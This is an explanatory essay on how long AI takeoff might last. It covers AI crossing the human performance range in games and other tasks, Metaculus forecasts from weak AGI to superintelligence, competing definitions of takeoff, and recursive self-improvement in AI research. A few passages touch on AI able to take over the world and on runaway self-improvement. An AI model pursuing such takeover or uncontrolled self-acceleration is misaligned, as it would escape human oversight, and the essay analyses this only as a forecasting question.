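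Yudkowsky's reason is that human brains share one design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky compares to engine tweaks, but these are far smaller than the differences in design between a human brain and a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky also thinks evolution equipped people poorly for science. People need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper, so he finds it amazing that Einstein could do physics with a human brain.

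Nick Bostrom made a similar comparison in *Superintelligence*, where he suggested that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. Barnett (2019) quotes his slogan, "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station", in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*. But Bostrom compares the human range only with the gap above Einstein, while Yudkowsky also compares it with the gap below the village idiot. If Einstein were 500 points above the village idiot on some scale of intelligence, and a superintelligence were 1,000 points above Einstein, Bostrom would be right, but the wait between weak and strong AGI could still be long.

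In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander illustrates the two scales with example dates. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, someone using the everyday scale might expect it to reach an average person's level in 2040 and Einstein's in 2050. On Yudkowsky's scale, AI could reach the average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

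The argument from shared anatomy may prove too much, because it would also apply to mice. A reader of Overcoming Bias, a blog that discussed the essay, pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and suggested that Yudkowsky had therefore understated his point. But mice can't do physics, so brains with the same parts can differ enormously in what they can do.

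### The case for a wide range

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Many people who look at achievements instead of brains agree with him. In mathematics, theoretical physics, fiction and programming, the median practitioner often seems closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. The median adult could not have come up with general relativity or usefully helped Einstein with it.

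In chess, we can estimate the gap roughly from Elo ratings, which predict results. A player with a 400-point advantage should score ten points for every one the opponent scores. Beginners are rated about 800 and average players about 1500, while the highest rating ever, Magnus Carlsen's, is 2882. The average player is therefore 700 points above a beginner and 1,382 below Carlsen. An average player should score about 56 points for every one a beginner scores, and Carlsen should score about 2,850 for every one the average player scores.

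AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects similar comparisons from other fields. A 1957 study of research laboratories found that the top scientists were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were the most numerous. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These people had all chosen the field and were presumably better at it than most adults, so the gap between the median adult and the best performers would be larger.

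Such ratios don't measure ability on one common scale, though. Alexander considers a measure of brain size relative to body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is the larger one if we divide the scores (five times against three), but the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger if we subtract them (5 points against 2). The same problem affects a 1960s study that a commenter describes in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*. To learn a task, chimpanzees needed 1,310 attempts (presumably), children aged four to six needed 760 and the best humans 138. The two gaps are about equal by subtraction, but the gap among humans is much larger by division. Young children are also a poor stand-in for the median adult.

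*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) questions whether anyone can rank minds on a single scale. If not, there is a separate distance from the village idiot to Einstein for each skill.

### Why similar brains perform so differently

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, thinks both sides infer too much from human variation. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in ability no matter how hard it was to improve the human brain. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it.

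AI Impacts gives the extreme example of a brain-dead person, whose brain may have almost the same structure as a healthy person's. Nobody would conclude from this similarity that an AI at the brain-dead person's level is close to the healthy person's level. Similar design is therefore weak evidence that AI will move quickly from one level to the next. A large difference in output is also weak evidence of a long wait, because a small repair might be enough to remove it.

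Much of the difference in output also comes from practice. Barnett points out that he has hardly played chess, while Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five. Barnett thinks people differ much less in how fast they learn than in what they have learned. If he is right, a machine that learned as well as a typical person might need only a great deal of practice, rather than a new design, to match the best people, and many copies of it could practice at once.

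This works best where a system can practice quickly. By Barnett's figures, AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, needed 100 million games to reach the level of the champion Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000. That is about 2,000 times as many, but AlphaGo could play games against itself very quickly. A system can't run 100 million companies to learn management, or wait for the results of 100 million drug trials. In such fields, it could stay at the typical level for much longer, even if the best managers differ from average ones mainly in experience.

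On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander suggests why AI might cross the human range quickly even if it is wide. Perhaps mice score 10 on some scale of intelligence, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. Most of the distance from mice to Einstein would then be within the human range. But humans evolved from ape-like ancestors quickly by evolutionary standards, which would suggest that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander presents this as speculation and notes that it doesn't match the slow progress of chess programs and self-driving cars.

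### How long machines took to cross the range

AI Impacts also studied how long machines took to get from a low human level to a high one at particular tasks.

| Task | Lower endpoint | Upper endpoint | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner's rating, 1957 | higher rating than any human's, 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | beginner, about 1956 | draws with the world champion, 1994 | about 38 |
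| Go | better than beginners, by 1987 | wins against the top-ranked player, 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | beats a new player, 1998 | beats a strong professional, 2018 | about 21 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | just below expert level, 1996 | level with ophthalmologists, 2016 | 10 or 20 |
| Recognising images | untrained person, 2012 | trained person, 2015 | 3 |

The longest crossing took about 16 times as long as the shortest, partly because the endpoints differ so much. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the crossing with a program rated about 800, according to a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. It ends the crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and the best human, Garry Kasparov, was rated 2851. The computer Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't show which player is stronger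 overall. Ending the crossing at that match would make it 40 years long.

The dates for Go depend more on judgement. Early programs didn't play in human tournaments, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on experts' informed guesses for the starting point. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. By October, a new version could win 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke. Grace reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version would win more than half.

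AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* acknowledges that its data is somewhat unreliable. Its evidence that Arthur Samuel's program had reached beginner level by 1956 is an apparent rise in IBM's share price after the company showed the program to shareholders. At the top of the human range, the program Chinook was close to the level of the champion, Marion Tinsley, but never beat him. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because he had cancer.

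*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) measures a 21-year period that ends with a match against a professional who ranked about 13th that season, not the world's best player. The period starts with the original StarCraft and ends with its sequel, and the result also depends on whether the machine may give commands faster than a person can. In October 2019, ten months after that match, DeepMind said its program AlphaStar could defeat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019). If a million people play, that leaves 2,000 it could not defeat, so a system at the 99.8th percentile may still be some way below the best player.

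In image recognition, programs took only three years to go from median to best human performance, but the human range in that comparison is narrow. The task is to name the object in a picture, with five guesses allowed. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people tried the task, and their median error rate was 19%. The upper level was 5.1%, the error rate of the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred pictures. Nobody trains for years to win at this, so a human champion could probably do far better. Programs went from 15.3% errors in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015, after at least 14 years of doing worse than untrained people.

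AI had very little of the human range to cross in detecting diabetic eye disease. The first program, in 1996, found 88.4% of cases and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy eyes. Ophthalmologists averaged 82% and 95%, so the program missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. In 2016, Google's program reached 97.5% and 93.4%, on a par with eight ophthalmologists. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* puts the crossing at about ten years, although these dates are twenty years apart. Even ten years is a long time for such a small improvement.

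### How much these times say about the wait

All the crossing times for games start at beginner level, whereas the wait between weak and strong AGI starts at the median person's level. How much this matters depends on the reference group. The median adult in the world is probably a beginner at chess or doesn't play, in which case 49 years is the right figure. If we instead start from the average player's rating of 1500 and assume that programs improved at a steady rate, the crossing took about 33 years.

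Go programs took decades to get from amateur to champion level, but a single new method made most of the final improvement in a few months. In 1997, the best program needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an 11-year-old. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a handicap. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one.

A reader of Slate Star Codex attributes the slow progress in chess to the way the programs worked, which was by searching through possible moves and replies. A position has roughly 35 legal moves, so a simple program needs about 35 times as much computing power, or about five doublings, to look one move further ahead. Exponential growth in computing power therefore increased the search depth by only a steady amount each decade. Human experts ignore most moves because they can see that those moves are bad, and AlphaGo learned to do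 something similar. Programs that use different methods can therefore cross the same human range at very different speeds.

The choice of tasks also makes machines look slow to cross the human range. Another reader argues that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance. Nobody organised a long series of arithmetic matches, because machines were soon far ahead. AI Impacts admits that most of its examples are board games and that it did not investigate arithmetic. Data on the middle of the human range is also scarce. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began as an attempt to measure how long machines took to go from average to superhuman skill, but its author changed the project's focus, partly because people had tested some programs only against experts.

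Calendar years are also a poor measure of how much work the developers did. If going from median to best human performance takes 100 researcher-years, ten researchers need ten years, while 1,000 could in theory do it in five weeks. Research rarely divides so neatly, but small teams with slow computers wrote the early chess and draughts programs, whereas AI companies now have thousands of staff and far more computing power. Similar tasks today are therefore more likely to take less time than those programs did than to take more.

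### Recent tests with novice and expert levels

Few recent tests measure people at more than one skill level. ARC-AGI-3 has a baseline for ordinary players who finish a level but none for the best players, so it can't measure the gap between the two groups.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, comes closer in cybersecurity, because it grades tasks by the experience a person would need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that models completed about 50% of apprentice-level tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025, the institute tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. Because models first completed expert-level tasks while still failing about half of the apprentice-level ones, no single date marks the move from apprentice to expert. The grades are also not based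 on people's measured results, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that a model equals the median apprentice.

Some of the most striking results can't be placed on a scale of human performance. One example is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. Without a human scale, these scores don't show that AI climbed from the bottom of the human range to the top in those 14 months.

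These percentages measure the share of problems solved, not the share of people outperformed. Nearly all adults would score zero. If only one adult in 10,000 could solve any of the problems, a system that scored 5% was already above the 99.99th percentile of adults, and the rise to 97.6% could add at most a hundredth of a percentile point. The rise in rank among research mathematicians may have been large, but measuring it would require their scores. Because mathematicians specialize, a system could also outscore every one of them by solving a few problems in each branch, yet still be worse in each branch than that branch's leading expert.

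The two scores also come from different sets of problems. The original set had 50, while the corrected version that Epoch AI published in June 2026 has 43. The correction addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. Errors in the answer key can cause correct answers to be marked wrong, so the early score may have been too low, but this can explain only a little of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a system that scored 5% would have solved about 9% of the rest.

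### From single skills to a general system

Even perfect crossing times for every skill would not directly give the wait between weak and strong AGI. A system is weak AGI once its last common skill reaches the typical level, and strong AGI once its last skill reaches the best human level. Those may be different skills, as in this invented example:

| Skill | Reaches the typical level | Reaches the best human level | Years between |
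|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2022 | 2027 | 5 |
| Writing fiction | 2023 | 2033 | 10 |
| Learning an office job | 2028 | 2030 | 2 |

Weak AGI arrives in 2028 and strong AGI in 2033, a wait of five years. The wait has to be at least two years, because learning an office job reaches the typical level only in 2028 and takes two more years to reach the best. It can be at most ten years, because fiction, the last skill to reach the best level, takes ten years to get there from the typical level, which it reaches by 2028. The same reasoning works for any number of skills. If a skill's crossing time is how long it takes to go from the typical level to the best, the wait is at least the crossing time of the last skill to reach the typical level and at most the crossing time of the last skill to reach the best.

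A long crossing that began early therefore adds little or nothing to the wait. The crossing in chess took 49 years, but machines finished it in 2006. Today's systems are far ahead in some skills and behind in others, so the wait depends on how long the late ones will take. Learning on the job over weeks or months is probably one of them, and AI Impacts has no crossing time for anything like it.

Legg's three to six years is compatible with this record, but so is almost any figure between a few years and several decades. The record is better evidence against the idea that machines must go from typical to best human performance within days. All six crossings took at least three years, including the shortest, where the top human performers had practised on only a few hundred pictures. A general system could still be faster if one improvement, such as better learning, raised all its late skills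 together.

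## How the starting point changes the length of takeoff

Takeoff length is the time from the chosen AGI threshold to superintelligence. Measuring from weak AGI instead of strong AGI makes takeoff longer by the time between the two, regardless of when superintelligence arrives.

Shane Legg expects three to six years to pass between what he calls minimal AGI and full AGI. If superintelligence came one year after full AGI, takeoff would last one year counted from full AGI and four to seven years counted from minimal AGI. Superintelligence would arrive on the same day either way, although the longer figure sounds more reassuring. Using the lower threshold can at most give people an earlier warning.

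### An example with ten steps

Suppose that ten equal steps in ability lead from weak AGI to superintelligence, and that strong AGI comes after the fifth. The first step takes 12 months, and each later step takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. All these numbers are invented. The first n steps take 12 × (1 − 0.8^n) / (1 − 0.8) months, or 60 × (1 − 0.8^n) months.

The ten steps from weak AGI take about 54 months. Strong AGI, the halfway point in ability, comes after the first five, which take about 40 months, or three-quarters of the total. Takeoff therefore lasts about 54 months measured from weak AGI and about 13 measured from strong AGI.

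How much the threshold matters depends on whether progress speeds up. Each case in the table still has ten steps, and the first still takes 12 months, but the cases differ in how long each later step takes relative to the one before.

| Length of each step compared with the last | Takeoff from weak AGI | Takeoff from strong AGI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 times as long | 30 months | 2 months | 13.9 |
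| 0.8 times as long | 54 months | 13 months | 4.1 |
| equally long | 120 months | 60 months | 2.0 |
| 1.25 times as long | 399 months | 301 months | 1.3 |

If progress slows down, the choice of threshold changes the length of takeoff by only about a third. If progress speeds up sharply, two people who expect the same events can give lengths of two months and two and a half years because they use different thresholds. People who expect AI to speed up its own development therefore have the most reason to state their threshold.

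The example assumes that ability can be measured on a single scale, though nobody has such a scale, and that systems reach the thresholds in order. They might not, because superintelligence has to exceed the best humans in nearly all fields, whereas Legg's minimal AGI has to do every cognitive task that people can typically do. A system that surpassed the best humans at almost everything but failed at one everyday task would count as superintelligence before it counted as weak AGI, so the length of takeoff would be negative.

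### The Metaculus question on months to superintelligence

The Metaculus user casens (2021) asked how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will follow, in the question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*.

| Date of the forecast | Median | Interquartile range | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 months | 12.1 to 142 | 283 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 months | 8.2 to 120 | 320 |
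| October 2025 | 32.8 months | 9.5 to 135 | 332 |
| October 2026 | 28.1 months | 8.45 to 117 | 357 |

The median fell by a third in two years, but most of the fall came before July 2025, and the median rose again that autumn. Older figures vary even more. Scene Wiki's *Superintelligence* quotes a figure of 41 months from the blog Astral Codex Ten, and a post discussed below mentions about 10 months. Both figures apparently come from this question.

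The forecast ranges are very wide. In the latest forecast, forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance that superintelligence would follow within nine months and about the same chance that it would take nearly ten years or longer. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters also gave a 12% chance that it would take more than 50 years and a 1% chance that it would take less than a day.

### What the question counts as superintelligence

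The question's definition of superintelligence sets a lower bar than most people would expect, although its title suggests that it measures takeoff from weak AGI. Grilo (2025) quotes the definition in the discussion below the post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*. The AI only has to equal the best humans, since it must perform any task that humans could perform in 2021 "as well or superior to the best humans in their domain".

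By contrast, Scene Wiki's page quotes a definition under which superintelligence "very significantly surpasses humans" at about 100% of cognitive tasks. The Metaculus threshold is much closer to strong AGI, so the 28.1 months are mostly the wait between weak and strong AGI. In the ten-step example, a forecaster using the Metaculus definition would answer about 40 months, not 54.

The definition also includes physical work, which the definition of strong AGI does not. Its examples include serving food and competing at the top of physical sports, alongside psychotherapy and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The AI may use different programs and design different robots for different tasks, such as football and brain surgery, and it has up to seven days to learn or invent any ability it lacks.

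Legg's estimate of three to six years (36 to 72 months) is somewhat longer than the Metaculus median and well within the interquartile range. But the Metaculus period starts when a system passes the weak question's four tests, according to a commenter on Grilo's post, and a system could do that before it was weak AGI. The period also ends only when AI has mastered physical tasks. Both differences should make the Metaculus period longer than Legg's, so the Metaculus forecasters probably expect faster progress than he does.

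### The oracle question

A companion question, Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), concerns the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent "oracle". An oracle is usually a system that answers questions but does not act in the world. The question's author is Barnett, whose essay on human abilities came up in the discussion of practice.

The median for the oracle was 19.7 months in December 2024 and 19.1 in March 2025. In October 2025 it was 22.4 months, about ten months less than the median for superintelligent AI. The shorter wait makes sense because an oracle doesn't need robots or have to manage long projects. The length of takeoff therefore depends on its endpoint as well as its starting point.

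The upper quartiles are harder to explain. In October 2025 the upper quartile was 159 months for the oracle and 135 for superintelligent AI. If an oracle only has to answer questions, anyone with a superintelligent AI could use it as one, so the oracle should not take longer at any percentile. The most likely reason for the gap is that different people answered the two questions, since the oracle question had about 240 forecasters and the other had 332.

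### Superintelligence before strong AGI?

The takeoff forecasts also seem to contradict the forecast arrival dates. Adding 28.1 months to the weak question's median, 3 September 2027, would seem to put superintelligence in January 2030. That is about ten months before the median for the strong question, which requires a system that can answer exam questions, write short programs and build a model car.

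People have noticed this problem for several years. A reader quoted in *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* pointed out that the forecast dates for weak and strong AGI were 11 years apart, although superintelligence was forecast to arrive about 10 months after the first AGI. A reply called this an inconsistency that people had pointed out at least twice before. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* later made the same comparison and found a gap of about 57 months between the weak and strong dates, against a forecast of 25.8 months from the first AGI to superintelligence.

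| Date of the forecasts | Gap between the weak and strong medians | Median wait for superintelligence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| undated, strong median in 2038 | about 132 months | about 10 months | 122 months |
| undated | about 57 months | 25.8 months | 31 months |
| October 2025 | 68 months | 32.8 months | 35 months |
| October 2026 | 38 months | 28.1 months | 10 months |

The strong question's requirement that the system assemble a model car can't explain why the strong date is later. The definition of superintelligence requires the best human performance in physical sports, and a system that can build robots for professional football could presumably build the car as well.

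The low threshold for superintelligence cannot explain the inconsistency either. The definition requires only equality with the best humans, but that is still far more than the strong question's four tests demand. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* reports that the two questions use the same definition of strong AI, but the text that Grilo quotes is much more demanding. The strong question does add two small requirements, that the system be unified and that the public know about it, so a superintelligence that is secret or made of many separate programs might not count at first.

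A better explanation is that the forecasts come from different groups of people. The latest Metaculus figures come from 357 forecasters for the wait and about 1,800 and 1,900 for the two arrival dates. People who choose to answer a question about takeoff may expect a faster one than the typical forecaster does. The takeoff question also gained only 25 forecasters in the past year, so some of its forecasts may be old. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* also suggests that the pool of forecasters is too small.

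Adding the medians is also wrong, because the median of a sum generally isn't the sum of the medians. Suppose that two stages of a project are each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 12 years, and that the length of one has no effect on the other. Each stage has a median of 2 years, so the medians add up to 4. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 13, 13, 14, 14 and 24 years, and their median is 13, because five of them include at least one 12-year stage.

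The Metaculus forecasts have the same lopsided shape. We can estimate the median date of superintelligence by fitting lognormal curves, which have a long tail of late dates, to the published quartiles and assuming that the wait from weak AGI to superintelligence doesn't depend on when weak AGI arrives. This puts the median around the start of 2032, more than a year after the median for strong AGI, and gives only about a 37% chance that superintelligence arrives by January 2030.

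| Date | Chance that a system has met the strong question's criteria | Estimated chance of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2028 | 25% | about 20% |
| 8 November 2030 | 50% | about 43% |
| October 2036 | 75% | about 66% |

Superintelligence is less likely than a pass on the strong question by each of these dates, as it should be. The contradiction disappears.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, because a person who expects slow progress will probably expect both a late weak AGI and a long wait afterwards. If a later weak AGI always meant a longer wait, the medians would add up and January 2030 would be correct. The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases, so adding medians explains much of the ten-month discrepancy, and perhaps all. Adding medians is a much less plausible explanation for the old discrepancy of 122 months, which probably reflected real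 inconsistency between groups of forecasters.

One commenter on *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* argued that nobody has shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods, especially for an event without precedent. Another replied that they still preferred Metaculus to a newspaper column on subjects they knew little about. Either commenter could still use these forecasts to see what a group believes, which requires much less accuracy than planning around a date.

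### Other starting lines

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* measures takeoff from a "human baseline", which is roughly the ability of a representative adult with access to modern information and tools. This baseline is close to weak AGI. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. In the first ten-step example, takeoff is moderate from either threshold because his categories are broad.

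His endpoint is less clear. He uses "superintelligence" for AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields, but he also describes a stronger form that vastly exceeds the combined intellectual ability of humanity. Reaching the second level could take much longer. Critics have objected that "human-level intelligence" is a poor starting point. One proposed starting when AI can match the average engineer's technical ability in at least one messy, real-world scientific field.

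Tom Davidson, who models the speed of AI progress, measures takeoff from when AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can automate 100%. The starting point is below weak AGI, because a system could do a fifth of the tasks and fail at the rest. The endpoint is probably between weak and strong AGI, because AI must be able to replace the people who do each task, including specialists, but need not match the best specialist in the world. Davidson's takeoff could therefore end before a takeoff measured from strong AGI began. In that case, forecasts of three years for the first and one year for the second would be compatible, because they would cover consecutive periods.

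Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines takeoff speed by economic growth. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. His definition doesn't require anyone to decide when AI reached human level.

Christiano expected even a "slow" takeoff in this sense to take only a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. One reader complained that the term suggested decades of life with human-level robots. In the same discussion, Christiano apparently said he expected the singularity, or runaway technological change, to come months rather than years after AI became better than humans at everything. He could therefore defend both a slow takeoff measured by the economy and a short one measured from a very high skill threshold.

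Economic measures also don't require a single starting date. Suppose that successive doublings of the economy take 16, 8, 4 and 2 years. The sequence lasts 30 years, but more than half of the total increase in output comes in the last two, so someone could call this a 30-year takeoff or a two-year one. Christiano's test uses the order of the doublings instead of a starting date.

But economic growth may not reflect what AI can do. In another Metaculus question, the median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, at which output takes almost ten years to double. Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligence about two and a half years after weak AGI, but they don't expect output to be growing fast enough to double in four years, even five years after AGI. Only 35 people answered the growth question, so the comparison is rough. Regulation, slow construction or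 human preferences could also hold back growth after machines had become extremely capable.

Another possible starting point is the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone. In December 2025, the project's central date for superintelligence was 38 months after its date for that milestone. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* similarly treats the automation of AI research as the critical event. It recommends putting safeguards in place before that point and monitoring for early signs of acceleration. A company could follow this advice without deciding whether its system was AGI.

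| Starting line | Finish | Start compared with weak AGI | Requires a judgement about AGI or human level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: representative adult with modern tools | superintelligence | about the same | yes |
| Davidson: 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% of cognitive tasks | earlier | no |
| Christiano: output doubles in four years | output doubles in one year | could be earlier or later | no |
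| AI Futures Project: Automated Coder | superintelligence | could be earlier or later | only at the finish |

Thresholds defined without the word AGI let people compare forecasts even if they disagree about what the word means. Someone who thinks GPT-6 Astra is AGI and someone who doesn't can still agree on whether a company has stopped employing programmers. These thresholds also describe changes that matter in themselves, such as faster research or growth, whereas the last skill a system needs to count as weak AGI could be trivial.

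They also have problems. Davidson's endpoint, like a strict definition of AGI, depends on when the last task is automated. If AI could automate 20% of tasks in 2028, 90% in 2030 and 100% in 2034, his takeoff would last six years, but only two if he ended it at 90%. People outside an AI company may be unable to tell whether it has an Automated Coder. And a four-year doubling of output can be confirmed only after the four years are over.

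### When the dispute outlasts the takeoff

Some researchers object to measuring takeoff from AGI at all. They expect people to debate for months or even years whether a system is AGI. It would therefore be odd to predict that superintelligence will follow within weeks of AGI, because people wouldn't agree on when AGI arrived.

Disagreement about whether existing systems count as AGI makes the start of takeoff uncertain. Jensen Huang said in March 2026 that AGI had already been achieved, while the median date for the weak AGI question is September 2027. These dates are about 18 months apart, which is longer than the 13-month takeoff from strong AGI in the first ten-step example. The same uncertainty affects Metaculus's 28.1-month interval. If judges eventually decided that GPT-6 Astra had met the weak criteria at its launch, the interval would start in September 2026 and end in January 2029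 instead of January 2030.

A comment on *Broad Timelines* compares AGI to a cloud and superintelligence to the sky above it. Both concepts are useful from a distance, but much less so up close. In 2015, the exact point at which AI would count as AGI hardly mattered, because a year or two was a small part of the expected wait. That point matters a great deal when measuring a takeoff that lasts one year.

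One response is to set a much higher threshold for AGI. In an online exchange about this objection, one researcher defined AGI as AI that can do every relevant intellectual task that human professionals do, more cheaply and quickly. Such an AI would already be far above human level at many tasks, so the researcher expected superintelligence to follow within months at most, and possibly within hours. The main exception was if only larger and longer training runs could remove the AI's remaining weaknesses, which might take two or three years.

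The critic replied that such a definition was too sensitive to the final tasks, which might be totally uninteresting. The defender answered that the word "relevant" excluded those tasks. The relevant ones were mainly those that would let AI take over the world or greatly accelerate AI research. This makes the threshold more useful but changes its meaning. A takeoff measured from when AI can transform research is likely to be short because of that starting point, and we can infer little from its length about the wait from weak AGI.

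One Manifold market uses polls to mark the start and end of takeoff. Traders bet on whether six months or fewer will pass between a majority in a monthly poll saying that weak AGI exists and a majority in a similar poll saying that weak superintelligence exists. The polls leave both terms undefined, except that neither requires the ability to manipulate the physical world. When the market opened, a third of respondents already thought weak AGI existed, and the trend pointed to a majority by February 2025.

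This gives the takeoff a definite start and finish, but it measures a change in beliefs. If people resisted the word AGI for years and then accepted both terms after one impressive release, the market would show a very fast takeoff even if the systems had improved steadily.

People who want to know how much time remains before superintelligence can ask for its date directly. This avoids the dispute over when takeoff starts, although they still need to agree on what superintelligence means. Grilo offered to bet $10,000 that the Metaculus question on superintelligence would not resolve by the end of 2028, and said the bet was only about the date of superintelligence. A commenter objected that the question might never resolve clearly even if superintelligence arrived, because it counts months from an ambiguously defined weak AGI. Grilo replied that no money would change hands if the question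 resolved ambiguously.

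## Whether median skill is enough to speed up AI research

Measuring takeoff from weak AGI makes the most sense if weak AGI speeds up AI progress. This could happen through a feedback loop, in which AI helps with the research that produces better AI, which then helps more. But if the loop starts years before or after weak AGI, the date of weak AGI is a poor guide to takeoff.

### How the feedback loop works

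In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable successors, a process now called recursive self-improvement. Human researchers, AI agents, automated tests and data centres can carry out this process together. It does not require a program to rewrite its own code, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

Researchers use AI to help them find algorithms that reach the same ability with less computing power. A company then uses these algorithms to train a more capable system on the chips it already has, and that system helps more with finding the next algorithms. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) reserves the term recursive self-improvement for gains that continue along a sequence of systems, so one model helping to train its successor would not be enough.

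Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why it might not. Improvements may become harder to find, and the loop may run short of chips, data or human judgement. They calculate the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities, all in proportional terms:

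- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

Suppose the strength is 0.5 and a company hires more researchers, who improve its algorithms. The better AI eventually leads to a further improvement half as large as the first, then one a quarter as large, and so on, for a total of twice the original improvement. If the strength is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, and progress keeps accelerating even if the company hires no more researchers and buys no more chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

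Nothing in this calculation refers to a typical person. What matters is which skills AI research is short of, and people disagree about that.

### The case that research needs rare expertise

A typical adult can't do AI research, even after a month of training. That is why AI companies don't hire thousands of typical adults as researchers, although they already could. On this view, weak AGI would give the companies a huge supply of labor they have little use for.

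The shortage of computing power strengthens the argument. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Thousands of extra workers could propose more experiments, but they would have to share the same chips, and choosing which experiments to run takes the judgement of an experienced researcher.

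Amdahl's law also limits how much a project can gain from speeding up only the easy work. If routine tasks take up 80% of a project and AI does them instantly, the project goes five times as fast. If they take up 50%, it goes only twice as fast, however many AI workers the company has. For example, human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

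### The case for many ordinary workers

Most of the working day at an AI company doesn't require exceptional skill. People watch training runs, repair broken software, prepare data and answer each other's technical questions. AI copies could do this work around the clock, leaving researchers more time for harder problems. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which people still set the direction and companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

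OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers some support from the company's own records. Posts in a main channel for technical help have declined. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments had fewer visitors in 2026, and one stopped holding them.

In principle, extra copies can also make up for lower skill. Cunningham and colleagues measure skill with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By the estimates they cite, one extra point is worth about as much as 16–35% more copies. A system ten points weaker would therefore need roughly 4.5 to 20 times as many copies to do the same amount of research.

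This trade works only if the copies can divide the work. A thousand people who can't tell why an experiment failed may do no better than one. Some experiments also have to run in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that such limits could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI has automated research.

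The word "ordinary" is also misleading, because the people who do supporting work at an AI company are mostly trained engineers. A typical adult could check labels on pictures, but not find out why a cluster of several thousand chips keeps crashing. The argument is therefore much stronger for copies of the median research engineer than for copies of the median adult. A system could match that engineer at work and still be unable to do unrelated tasks, such as planning a wedding.

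### The case for an expert with gaps

If so, the loop could start before weak AGI exists, because a system that excelled at coding and experiments could speed up research even if it failed at tasks any adult can do.

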